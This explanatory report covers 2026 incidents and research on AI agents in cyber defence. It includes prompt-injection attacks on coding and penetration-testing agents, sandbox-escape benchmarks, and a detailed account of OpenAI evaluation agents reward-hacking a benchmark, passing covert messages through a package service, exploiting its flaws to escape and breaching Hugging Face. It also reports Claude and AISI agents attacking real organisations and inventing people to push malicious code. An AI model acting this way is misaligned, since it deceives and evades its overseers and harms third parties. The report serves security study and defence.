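Friendly Fire fell outside both companies' policies for reporting flaws, but the researchers told them about it. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity* reports that neither company had answered a request for comment by publication. Neither appears to have replied publicly since.

On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, so users of those plans can now be exposed to attacks of this kind without turning it on. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention Friendly Fire, but it describes several recent safeguards. One scans the files and web pages that Claude reads and warns the model about likely injections. Another is meant to block any attempt to send secrets or private code outside the organisation. Anthropic also strengthened the classifier after the safety company Apollo Research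 attacked it, and the share of Apollo's attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's auto-review mode.

These are good results for Claude, but ten trials of one scenario provide less evidence than trials of ten different scenarios. With only 72 scenarios tested, attacks could still work in up to about 4% of similar ones. Trajectory Labs also tuned the attacks to an older model, Opus 4.7, whereas a determined attacker would tune them to the model in use. Anthropic's examples of the harm tested are data theft, financial fraud and stolen login details, so the test may not have included a security review in which the agent runs a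 planted program.

On 26 August the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that got Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to execute hostile code it had downloaded. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that the main version worked in three of five runs, and two configurations of a second version worked in three and four of five. Those samples are too small to give a reliable rate, but they show that auto mode was vulnerable despite zero successes in 720. In July Anthropic's Cat Wu had said "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", according to Willison (2026).

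Willison reports that in a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command that would have done so. He also says the attack differed from a typical prompt injection because Claude never followed an instruction from the attacker's website. Instead, it ran ordinary-looking code without noticing that the downloaded files had changed what the code would do. A filter that looks for planted instructions could easily miss this.

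### Should agents be kept out of critical defence?

The AI Now Institute advises organisations not to use AI agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. Its argument rests on four premises:

1. Language models cannot reliably separate data from instructions.
2. Security review requires reading untrusted data.
3. A review agent has to be able to act in order to be useful.
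4. Human approval fails under time pressure.

If all four are true, any agent useful enough to do the work will sometimes act for an attacker, and people will not reliably stop it.

Few specialists dispute that models can confuse data with instructions, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has published a similar view. But companies already rely on imperfect tools such as antivirus software, so the error rate matters. In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without auto mode, or about twice in 2,160 attempts.

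Friendly Fire may also depend less on models confusing data with instructions than the institute suggests. The planted files misrepresented the project but did not openly order the agent to do anything. A model that never mistook data for instructions could still believe a false description. Better judgement might help with this, so the institute's further claim that better models cannot solve the problem is uncertain. The evidence so far is discouraging, because the newer models noticed more of the deception but still ran the program.

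The premise about untrusted data is harder to dispute, since reviewing a stranger's library requires reading it. Companies can reduce their exposure by using agents only on code their own staff wrote, but most of that code depends on other people's libraries.

The AI Now Institute's case is weakest on whether a reviewing agent needs the power to act. Some useful reviewers can only read code and post comments, like the one that refused hackerbot-claw's instructions. An agent that needs to run code can often do so on a disposable machine that holds no credentials. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of the AI security company Polygraf AI similarly blames the practice of giving a single process untrusted data, the power to run commands and access to sensitive systems. The institute replies that sandboxes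 have flaws too, and cites two found in Claude Code's sandbox in 2026. That is a fair warning, but Friendly Fire did not include a sandbox escape, and needing a second flaw makes an attacker's job harder.

Anthropic's own research supports the premise about human approval. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary permission requests. Only 13.6% rejected it, and the rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone, and 110 would still have got through.

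The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. The commands were also obviously dangerous, and both people and classifiers would probably do worse with a command as well disguised as Friendly Fire's. The best objection to the premise is that, according to the same announcement, Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to approve single actions but 39% of the plans Claude proposes. People may be much better at judging a few important decisions than hundreds of small ones.

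Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also depends on how much harm would come from doing without agents. ITPro reports OpenAI's claim that one of its models found thousands of flaws in the Linux kernel, and a defender who gives up such tools may leave flaws for attackers to find. The institute's advice is persuasive for an agent that reads strangers' code while it has access to, for example, a power station's control systems, because one mistake could be disastrous. It is much less persuasive for an agent on an isolated machine whose findings an engineer checks. The institute would rule out that arrangement too if the findings informed security-critical decisions. Applied consistently, its advice would also exclude many of the read-only models that sort alerts, such as the one that helped catch the intrusion at Hugging Face.

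### Two products that lacked isolation

Two penetration tests support the case for isolation. In such tests, specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat et al., 2026) reports that a team at IBM Research tested two proprietary AI products in 2025 and achieved remote code execution on both.

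One product used AI agents to help programmers fix bugs reported on GitHub. Anyone could write a report, and the agents began work when the project's owner tagged it. The testers hid instructions in a report so that the owner saw only harmless text. The product's developers had treated the owner's tag as consent to "any and all actions performed by the agent". They had also restricted the agents to a list of approved commands, but some of those commands could start other programs.

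The testers then found they could reach copies of other projects that used the service. Existing monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal system.

The other product was a chatbot-building platform that let users run Python code. The model identified the code the testers requested as potentially unsafe, but wrote and ran it anyway. The testers could also run code through a debugging feature that bypassed the model, so even perfect judgement by the model would not have protected the platform. The underlying problem was that the code ran in an environment with unrestricted network access and sensitive information left in it. Data from one session could also remain available in later ones.

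Neither product was a security reviewer, and the team had access to the first product's source code, which sped up the work. The tests are still relevant to the dispute over Friendly Fire because user approval and command filters both failed, and tighter isolation would have prevented much of the harm. Eykholt and colleagues recommend treating any code an agent runs as untrusted and restricting its privileges and network connections. Rehberger gives similar advice, and Willison agrees.

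Running an agent in a sandbox protects the machine, but it does not ensure that the agent's review is correct. Even in a perfect sandbox, a deceived agent could report that a malicious library is safe, and the company might then install the library on machines that have no sandbox.

### Turning attacking agents against their owners

AI agents that carry out penetration tests have to read whatever the target system sends back. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) showed that a malicious web server could exploit this. They tested CAI, an agent framework whose development Mayoral-Vilches leads. The server returned text that the agent mistook for evidence of a flaw. The agent then tried to run commands that would have helped the server's owner attack the tester.

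The researchers tried 14 variants of the attack ten times each, and 128 of the 140 attempts succeeded (91%), in about 20 seconds on average. The paper also gives a success rate of 100%, but this means every variant worked at least once. After the researchers added four layers of defence, including isolated containers and filters on what the agent reads and runs, none of 140 attempts succeeded. They designed those defences with the same attacks in mind, so new attacks might succeed. They describe the protection as fragile. They also draw conclusions about AI security agents in general from tests of one framework.

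The server in this experiment did not need to distinguish a hired tester's agent from a criminal's. A company could therefore put misleading text on a decoy system to confuse an intruder's agent, waste its time or make it reveal itself. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning did not test this use and discuss decoys only as a way for criminals to steal credentials from security professionals.

The agent behind hackerbot-claw might have been vulnerable to such a trap. BoostSecurity identified it as OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. Eykholt and colleagues examined OpenClaw as it stood in February 2026 and found that its main session ran outside a sandbox by default. They also warned that OpenClaw could pick up malicious instructions from files and search results.

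Defenders would probably gain less from this weakness than attackers do. A careful attacker can run an agent on a rented machine that holds nothing valuable, while a company's review agent can often reach its source code and passwords. Misleading text meant for an attacker's agent could also confuse a customer's harmless AI assistant. Taking over the intruder's machine would be riskier still, because it may be illegal and the machine may belong to another victim. Using decoys to detect or delay an agent avoids most of these problems.

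## Sandboxes and the services they leave open

Isolation limits the damage a deceived agent can do, but few useful agents can work completely cut off from other systems. They may need to install software, download files or deliver results, so sandbox builders usually leave a route to the outside. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used such a route to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face.

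### Containers and virtual machines

A sandbox can limit which files a program reads, which other programs it affects and which machines it contacts. For AI agents, the sandbox is usually a container or a virtual machine. A *container* gives a program its own files and view of the network, but the program still uses the kernel of the host, the machine it runs on. That kernel enforces the separation, so an agent that exploits a flaw in it may gain control of the host. A *virtual machine* has its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor separates it from the host. An agent that takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host.

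Containers are popular with developers because they start quickly and use little memory. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) says that much open-source agent software relies on ordinary containers, while the largest providers typically use small virtual machines or an extra layer in front of the host's kernel. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The paper cites advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a container alone is generally not a strong security boundary. The centre recommends at least a virtual machine, with a container inside it to remove privileges the program doesn't need.

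A careless setting can undo either kind of isolation. For example, a developer may give a container more access to the host than it needs, and an agent can then escape without exploiting any software flaw.

### Permitted services and other ways out

Suppose a company wants an agent to test a program in a sandbox without internet access. The program depends on packages written by other people, and the agent may not know which ones until it starts work. The company could copy thousands of packages into the sandbox in advance, but it is easier to run a package service that fetches packages from public registries on request and keeps copies. The company then lets the sandbox contact only this service.

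Giving a sandboxed agent access to a package service is safer than giving it the whole internet, because the service is supposed to return only packages. But the service itself needs internet access and has to process requests that the agent writes. An agent that finds a flaw in the service may be able to use the service's connection, even if the sandbox's isolation is perfect.

An agent can also affect other systems if a program outside the sandbox relies on the sandbox's output. For example, a mail scanner may release an attachment because a malware sandbox labelled it "benign", or a build pipeline may publish a file an agent produced.

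These weaknesses need different repairs. Updating the host's kernel can fix a flaw in the isolation but not one in the package service. Repairing both would still not protect a company whose other programs run whatever the sandbox produces.

### Warnings at OpenAI in May and June

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI models find and exploit software flaws. The company had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI (2026) says it limited the agents' network access to installing packages through an internal service, JFrog's Artifactory.

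OpenAI's technical report of 26 August explains that the service was partly a safety measure, because it kept agents from contacting public registries directly. It also made package installation more reliable. Many of the agents shared one set of credentials for the service.

Agents had been misusing Artifactory for weeks before the intrusion. On 8 May an agent in a training run could not open online files it needed for its task, and it tried and failed to reach them through Artifactory. On 12 May another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages through the service. By 26 May agents had exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around then.

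On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym exploited another flaw and gained administrator control of the service. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. But the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, and it continued for another week.

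The monitoring tool had worked, and the responders already had several of the important facts. The failure was in the decision that followed. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and that its incident leaders did not yet understand why the message board mattered.

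Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use made Artifactory unavailable. While restoring it, responders discovered that agents had taken it over. They shut down the compromised copy and cancelled the agents' credentials. Early on 6 July they had a rebuilt version online, with tighter limits on what agents could request. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog that day.

### The restart on 7 July and the intrusion

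OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet through it again. OpenAI had blocked the routes it knew about, but the service had other flaws that nobody had reported. Microsoft had a similar problem with its Defender fixes. According to Willison, the notes for a later version of Artifactory list eight flaws credited to OpenAI.

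On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. One then tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent got around the controls by going through Artifactory, a permitted service.

The agents also took over a testing environment on the cloud platform Modal and used it to launch attacks. A Modal customer had left the environment open to anyone on the internet. Modal's chief technology officer said the platform itself was not compromised, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

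On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on a new message board. Early on 11 July an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to reveal secrets. That afternoon agents began running their own commands on the company's machines. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator access to several clusters, which are groups of machines that run services together.

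By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 production workers, the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service. They had downloaded four private code repositories and stolen credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system. They had also altered a private repository and opened a pull request that started its build pipeline, though nobody merged the change. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets or its published software.

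The best account of how many agents took part comes from two researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the agents ran on an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI never intended to release. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells.

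### How the two companies connected their investigations

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It had concluded that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but did not know who ran the system or which model it used. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data.

Two days later, a monitoring alert led OpenAI to agents attacking its own infrastructure. The agents read 956 stored secrets and used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to break out of a container. Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert.

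On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, so the companies realised they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. It had identified its own agents a week after the intrusion ended and four days after Hugging Face's public announcement.

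OpenAI has since extended a monitoring system that examines agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI estimates the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the estimate knowing what to look for. The alert would have helped only if staff had then made a better decision than the one in June.

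### Why automated dataset processing was exposed

Anyone can upload a dataset to Hugging Face, and the company's servers open it automatically, for example to display its first rows. Like mail scanners, these servers have to handle untrusted files, though they aren't security products. Some datasets come with loading code or settings that the server acts on, so processing a dataset can involve running something its uploader wrote.

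Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the malicious dataset used two such features to run code on a worker, and that the company has closed both. From there, the agents could go much further because the workers could reach credentials for other production systems.

On OpenAI's own systems, agents replaced a trusted item in Artifactory's store with one they controlled, to try to get another machine in the evaluation to fetch and run it. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. If one had, it would have run the agents' code because the item had a familiar name, much as pipelines did with Trivy's altered version labels.

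### AI triage and the models that refused to help

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and this triage caught the intrusion by connecting several signals. The company then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this analysis took hours instead of days.

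The triage did not catch the agents in time to prevent the theft. Hugging Face reported on a Thursday that it had detected them earlier that week, but they had been running commands since Saturday afternoon. The company has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend may have delayed its response.

OpenAI credits Hugging Face with stopping the attack, but that is probably only part of the explanation. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' interest in Hugging Face had already fallen sharply by 12 July, because many of their runs had ended and they had learned little that helped with their tasks. The delay might have done Hugging Face much more harm if the intruder had wanted to stay.

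Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with leading commercial models. The requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked them because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Running it on Hugging Face's own machines also kept the log, and any credentials in it, inside the company.

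A few weeks earlier, JFrog had seen filters block the analysis of malware whose author had added text to trigger them. At Hugging Face, ordinary evidence of an attack was enough to trigger the filters. OpenAI's agents had been working without such filters, so the restrictions hindered only the defender.

Hugging Face does not object to the existence of the filters, but it advises other companies to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider use of its models. Such programmes may work well for companies that join in advance, but they would be of little use to a small firm that discovers an intrusion at the weekend and has never applied.

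### What the agents were trying to achieve

In July, OpenAI said the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the ExploitGym benchmark, which they were intent on solving. Its August report explains why they turned to cheating. No model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and its creators had warned that some might be impossible. These 198 tasks were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

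Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to explore their sandbox and find the message board. Training had encouraged such behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It exploited a weakness in the setup, copied the original and received a reward for a correct answer. OpenAI found that agents increasingly cheated in this way and probed surrounding systems during training runs that contributed to the research model.

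Wijk and colleagues partly dispute this motive and conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to produce the final answer to any task. But they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, so they looked for ways to make cheating appear legitimate. They hoped records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would help.

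This account is more convincing than OpenAI's original one because it explains why agents that could already produce the answers kept attacking. It is also based on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. If it is right, keeping the answers off the internet would probably not have prevented the intrusion.

The three researchers who investigated spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they write that, apart from the removals they noted, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The researchers did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so the public explanation of how the sandbox failed comes mostly from OpenAI, which built the sandbox.

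In a September update, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI writes that it first saw the intrusion mainly as a security problem but now attributes it to models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Early experiments suggest that the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products can make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. But with tens of thousands of agents running, even a rare tendency could produce a few attacks. In July, one agent's discovery could also spread to hundreds of others.

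### Other disclosures in 2026

OpenAI's agents had to exploit a flaw to reach the internet, but in most of the other incidents disclosed in 2026, the internet connection was already open.

| Organisation | Access the agents were supposed to have | What allowed them to affect outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Package service only | Flaws in the package service |
| Anthropic | No internet | Connection left open by mistake |
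| Meta | No internet | Connection left open by mistake |
| UK AI Security Institute | Full internet | Agents misused the access they had |
| Vercel (researchers' demonstration) | Approved servers only | An approved server could pass data on |

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The prompt had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing company Irregular. Claude mostly exploited basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the break-ins.

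In one of these cases, an AI agent compromised a defensive tool without intending to. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, believing the registry was part of the exercise. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner that installed new packages to check them for malware. When the scanner installed the package, Claude's code ran and sent out the company's credentials. Claude then used those credentials to get into more of the company's systems.

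Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install, even though its job was to find unsafe ones. CodeRabbit had made much the same mistake with one of its tools. A scanner that installs strangers' packages needs to be isolated and should have no valuable credentials within reach. PyPI's own automated security system did remove the package.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility early on but persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it realised the targets were real, although it had already broken into a company's application. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three cases.

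On 6 August, Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that a similar incident had occurred. A Reuters report in The News identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites a report that the model had altered an unnamed company's internal systems. Irregular, which had also run this test, said the incident had the same cause Anthropic had described and did not involve a sandbox escape.

The UK AI Security Institute gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to an open-source project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code.

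Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions in one of its 35 runs. These figures may exaggerate the difference between the models because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and AISI shut down all the runs within an hour.

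No agent in that evaluation tried to break out of the virtual machine that protected AISI's other systems, so the incident is poor evidence about how strong the isolation was. It does show that if agents in a sandbox can use the internet freely, the sandbox protects the organisation running it much better than it protects everyone else.

Vercel Sandbox can restrict an agent to a list of approved servers. In October the security startup AIR demonstrated that an agent could get an approved server to pass data to one not on the list, according to *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026). The sandbox's own records would show only permitted connections. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. Its co-founder said Vercel needed time to work out a fix, and Vercel had not commented when the article appeared.

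### Measured attempts to escape

Marchand and colleagues built a benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, to measure how well agents can break out of containers. In each of its 18 tasks, an agent runs in a container with a planted weakness and must read a file on the host. The weaknesses range from careless settings to known flaws in the Linux kernel. The host is a virtual machine, so an agent that succeeds is still isolated from AISI's real systems.

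In the original tests, each model had five attempts at each task. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in about half of their attempts overall and in 40% of those at medium difficulty, but neither solved any of the hardest tasks. Many attempts cost about a dollar. Within two months, the researchers updated the paper to report that Claude Mythos Preview, with a much larger budget, had solved every task at least once.

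Mythos Preview still failed in 14 attempts, each time after damaging the sandbox, which then stopped responding. The researchers count a crash as a failure because it would end the agent's work and probably attract attention in a real system. This is reasonable, since OpenAI's responders learned how badly agents had compromised Artifactory only because it had stopped working. But a company whose evaluations crash often might restart them without investigating.

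The researchers told the agents to escape, planted a known flaw each time and used no active monitoring, so the results do not show how likely an agent is to escape from sandboxes in general. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, which summarises the earlier results, notes that every successful breakout used a previously disclosed vulnerability. A company that installed updates promptly and checked its settings would have removed most of these weaknesses.

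Such care is hard even for specialists building a test of sandbox security. While the researchers were developing the benchmark, models found four ways out that nobody had planted. Two of them used default login details that the team had left on the virtual machine. An ordinary software team would probably leave more gaps.

Nobody appears to have published an escape rate for current agents in a fully updated, carefully configured virtual machine. SandboxEscapeBench excludes attacks on the hypervisor. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of the software used to isolate agents, noted in June that no equivalent benchmark yet covered stronger isolation, such as small virtual machines.

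The evidence that stronger settings work therefore comes from individual cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes a test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, in which a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off an alert and got no data, but AISI said it could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure. A control also held on 9 July, when OpenAI refused the agent a direct internet connection, although the agent soon found a way around it.

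Better virtual machines would not have closed that route, because the agents would still have needed packages. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for this research and has removed Artifactory from the environment. *Airlock* (2026), a design from Imperial College London, instead routes all of an agent's outside communication through a second isolated machine. In tests, this slowed file operations and small network messages by less than 15% but cut network capacity by half or more. The second machine still has to process whatever the agent sends, so a flaw in it could give the agent a new way to escape.

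## Do AI agents raise the risk to defensive tools?

The agents that broke out of OpenAI's sandbox in July 2026 used unreported flaws in a package service that was partly there to contain them. If agents can find such flaws in one protective system, they can presumably find them in others. A short argument suggests that this endangers defensive tools more than most software:

1. Defensive tools must accept input that attackers choose.
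2. They hold unusual access.
3. AI agents make it cheaper to find and combine flaws.
4. Defenders cannot find and fix flaws as fast.

The conclusion that agents raise the risk to defensive tools more than to most software depends on how the first two premises combine with the other two. The first two were true long before AI agents existed, so they cannot explain a change on their own. The other two describe a change but apply to almost any program.

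### Hostile input and unusual access

Mail scanners, antivirus engines and AI analysts have to accept input that attackers choose, as websites and browsers do. The main difference is that defensive tools can refuse less of it. A scanner has to read even obsolete file formats, while a website's owner can reject file types that the site doesn't use.

Access varies more from tool to tool. Defender runs with SYSTEM privileges, and Trivy often runs in environments that hold credentials for publishing software, so both fit the second premise. A well-isolated malware sandbox and an AI reviewer that can only post comments don't fit it. Ordinary backup software may fit it too, so many defensive tools differ from other software only in combining wide access with input from strangers.

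Wide access doesn't make a flaw more likely to exist, but it gives attackers more reason to look for one.

### The December 2026 network test

The best evidence for the third premise is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), which reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network called Zero Energy, without human help, in every run that finished. AISI had deliberately left a weak route into its earlier simulated networks, but it left none in Zero Energy, so the models had to find their own.

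The network belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network had separate corporate, management and research areas, a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic and endpoint protection. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research area's Windows systems.

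| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). In April, Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete one of AISI's easier networks, succeeding in only three of ten attempts. The two newer models also formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its networks before.

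Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, as well as a built-in Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and a configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI compares this access to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. The test is therefore better evidence of what a model can do inside a network than of how it would get in.

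Other test conditions may have made the attack harder. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no real users or cloud services, so it offered fewer ways in. AISI did not test larger budgets or have a human guide the model, and it calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". But all the successes were on one network, so every run could exploit the same weaknesses.

The test included at least one defensive tool, endpoint protection, which did not stop the models. But the network had no security team, and no human or AI was responding to incidents. The endpoint protection might have raised alerts that would have ended a real attack if someone had read them. With no AI analyst reading the logs, the models had no reason to plant misleading text in them. The models also had no internet access, so they could not have compromised a tool through its maker, as the attackers did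 with Trivy. And their goal did not require them to attack a defensive tool.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once. The challenges covered network attacks, software flaws and evasion, so the model failed at most two on evasion. This is evidence that it can sometimes get past a defence, but does not show how reliably it can do so or whether it could take the defence over.

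### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The third premise combines two abilities, finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack, which have progressed unevenly. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws. On the index, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

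The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Epoch AI looked at 21 organisations, including companies that used Mythos Preview to secure their software. They recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But spending on the search also rose, and Epoch AI suggests that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget.

The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already checked it with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. This could mean that the new model was no better than the earlier scanners at finding flaws, or that curl had few left to find.

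Better exploitation can still reduce the work of finding flaws. A model that can build a working attack can check whether a suspected flaw is real, which saves people from investigating false alarms. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which both used Mythos Preview, also reported that it could combine minor flaws into a serious attack. This ability matters for defensive tools because companies usually fix the most severe flaws first and might postpone a low-rated one such as UnDefend.

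Epoch AI's review predates the Zero Energy test by almost six months, so its doubts about Mythos Preview are weak evidence about newer models. Irregular tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find unreported flaws in real software and hardware. Its success rate was 63% on the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% on the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top "Elite" category.

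Attacking with AI agents is also getting cheaper. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives AISI's costs for one long attempt on an earlier simulated network: about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. A low price per attempt may save little if the model usually fails, but at $1.19 an attempt, an attacker with thousands of possible targets can afford many failures.

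The third premise is therefore well supported for exploiting and combining flaws, and probably true for finding them. None of these results gives the cost of attacking a scanner or mail gateway.

### What attackers did in autumn 2026

On 24 November, a week before AISI published its test, the NCSC released *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post about real incidents in which attackers used AI agents, often through software designed for authorised penetration tests. The agency had observed "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers typically combined this software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

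The NCSC found that the agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned from failure and cost little to run. Agents can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. But the NCSC also found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

The agents were also noisy, which makes them fairly easy to detect and, for now, favours defensive tools. The NCSC warns that later attack software may be stealthier. Noise could also cause problems, because a team that receives many more alerts has more reason to let a language model dismiss some of them.

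A week later the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The two posts are compatible, because the first describes what criminals were doing with models they could easily get, and the second responds to what OpenAI's best models did without safeguards in a laboratory. The Decoder reports that open models trailed the best closed ones by about seven months on one of AISI's simulated networks. If that gap held, anyone could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027. AISI cautions that its comparison does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

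### Can defenders find and fix flaws as fast?

Defenders have the same kinds of model as attackers and some advantages in using them. A software maker can search its own source code for flaws before release, while an attacker often has only the finished product. The maker can also use the strongest models without hiding what it is doing.

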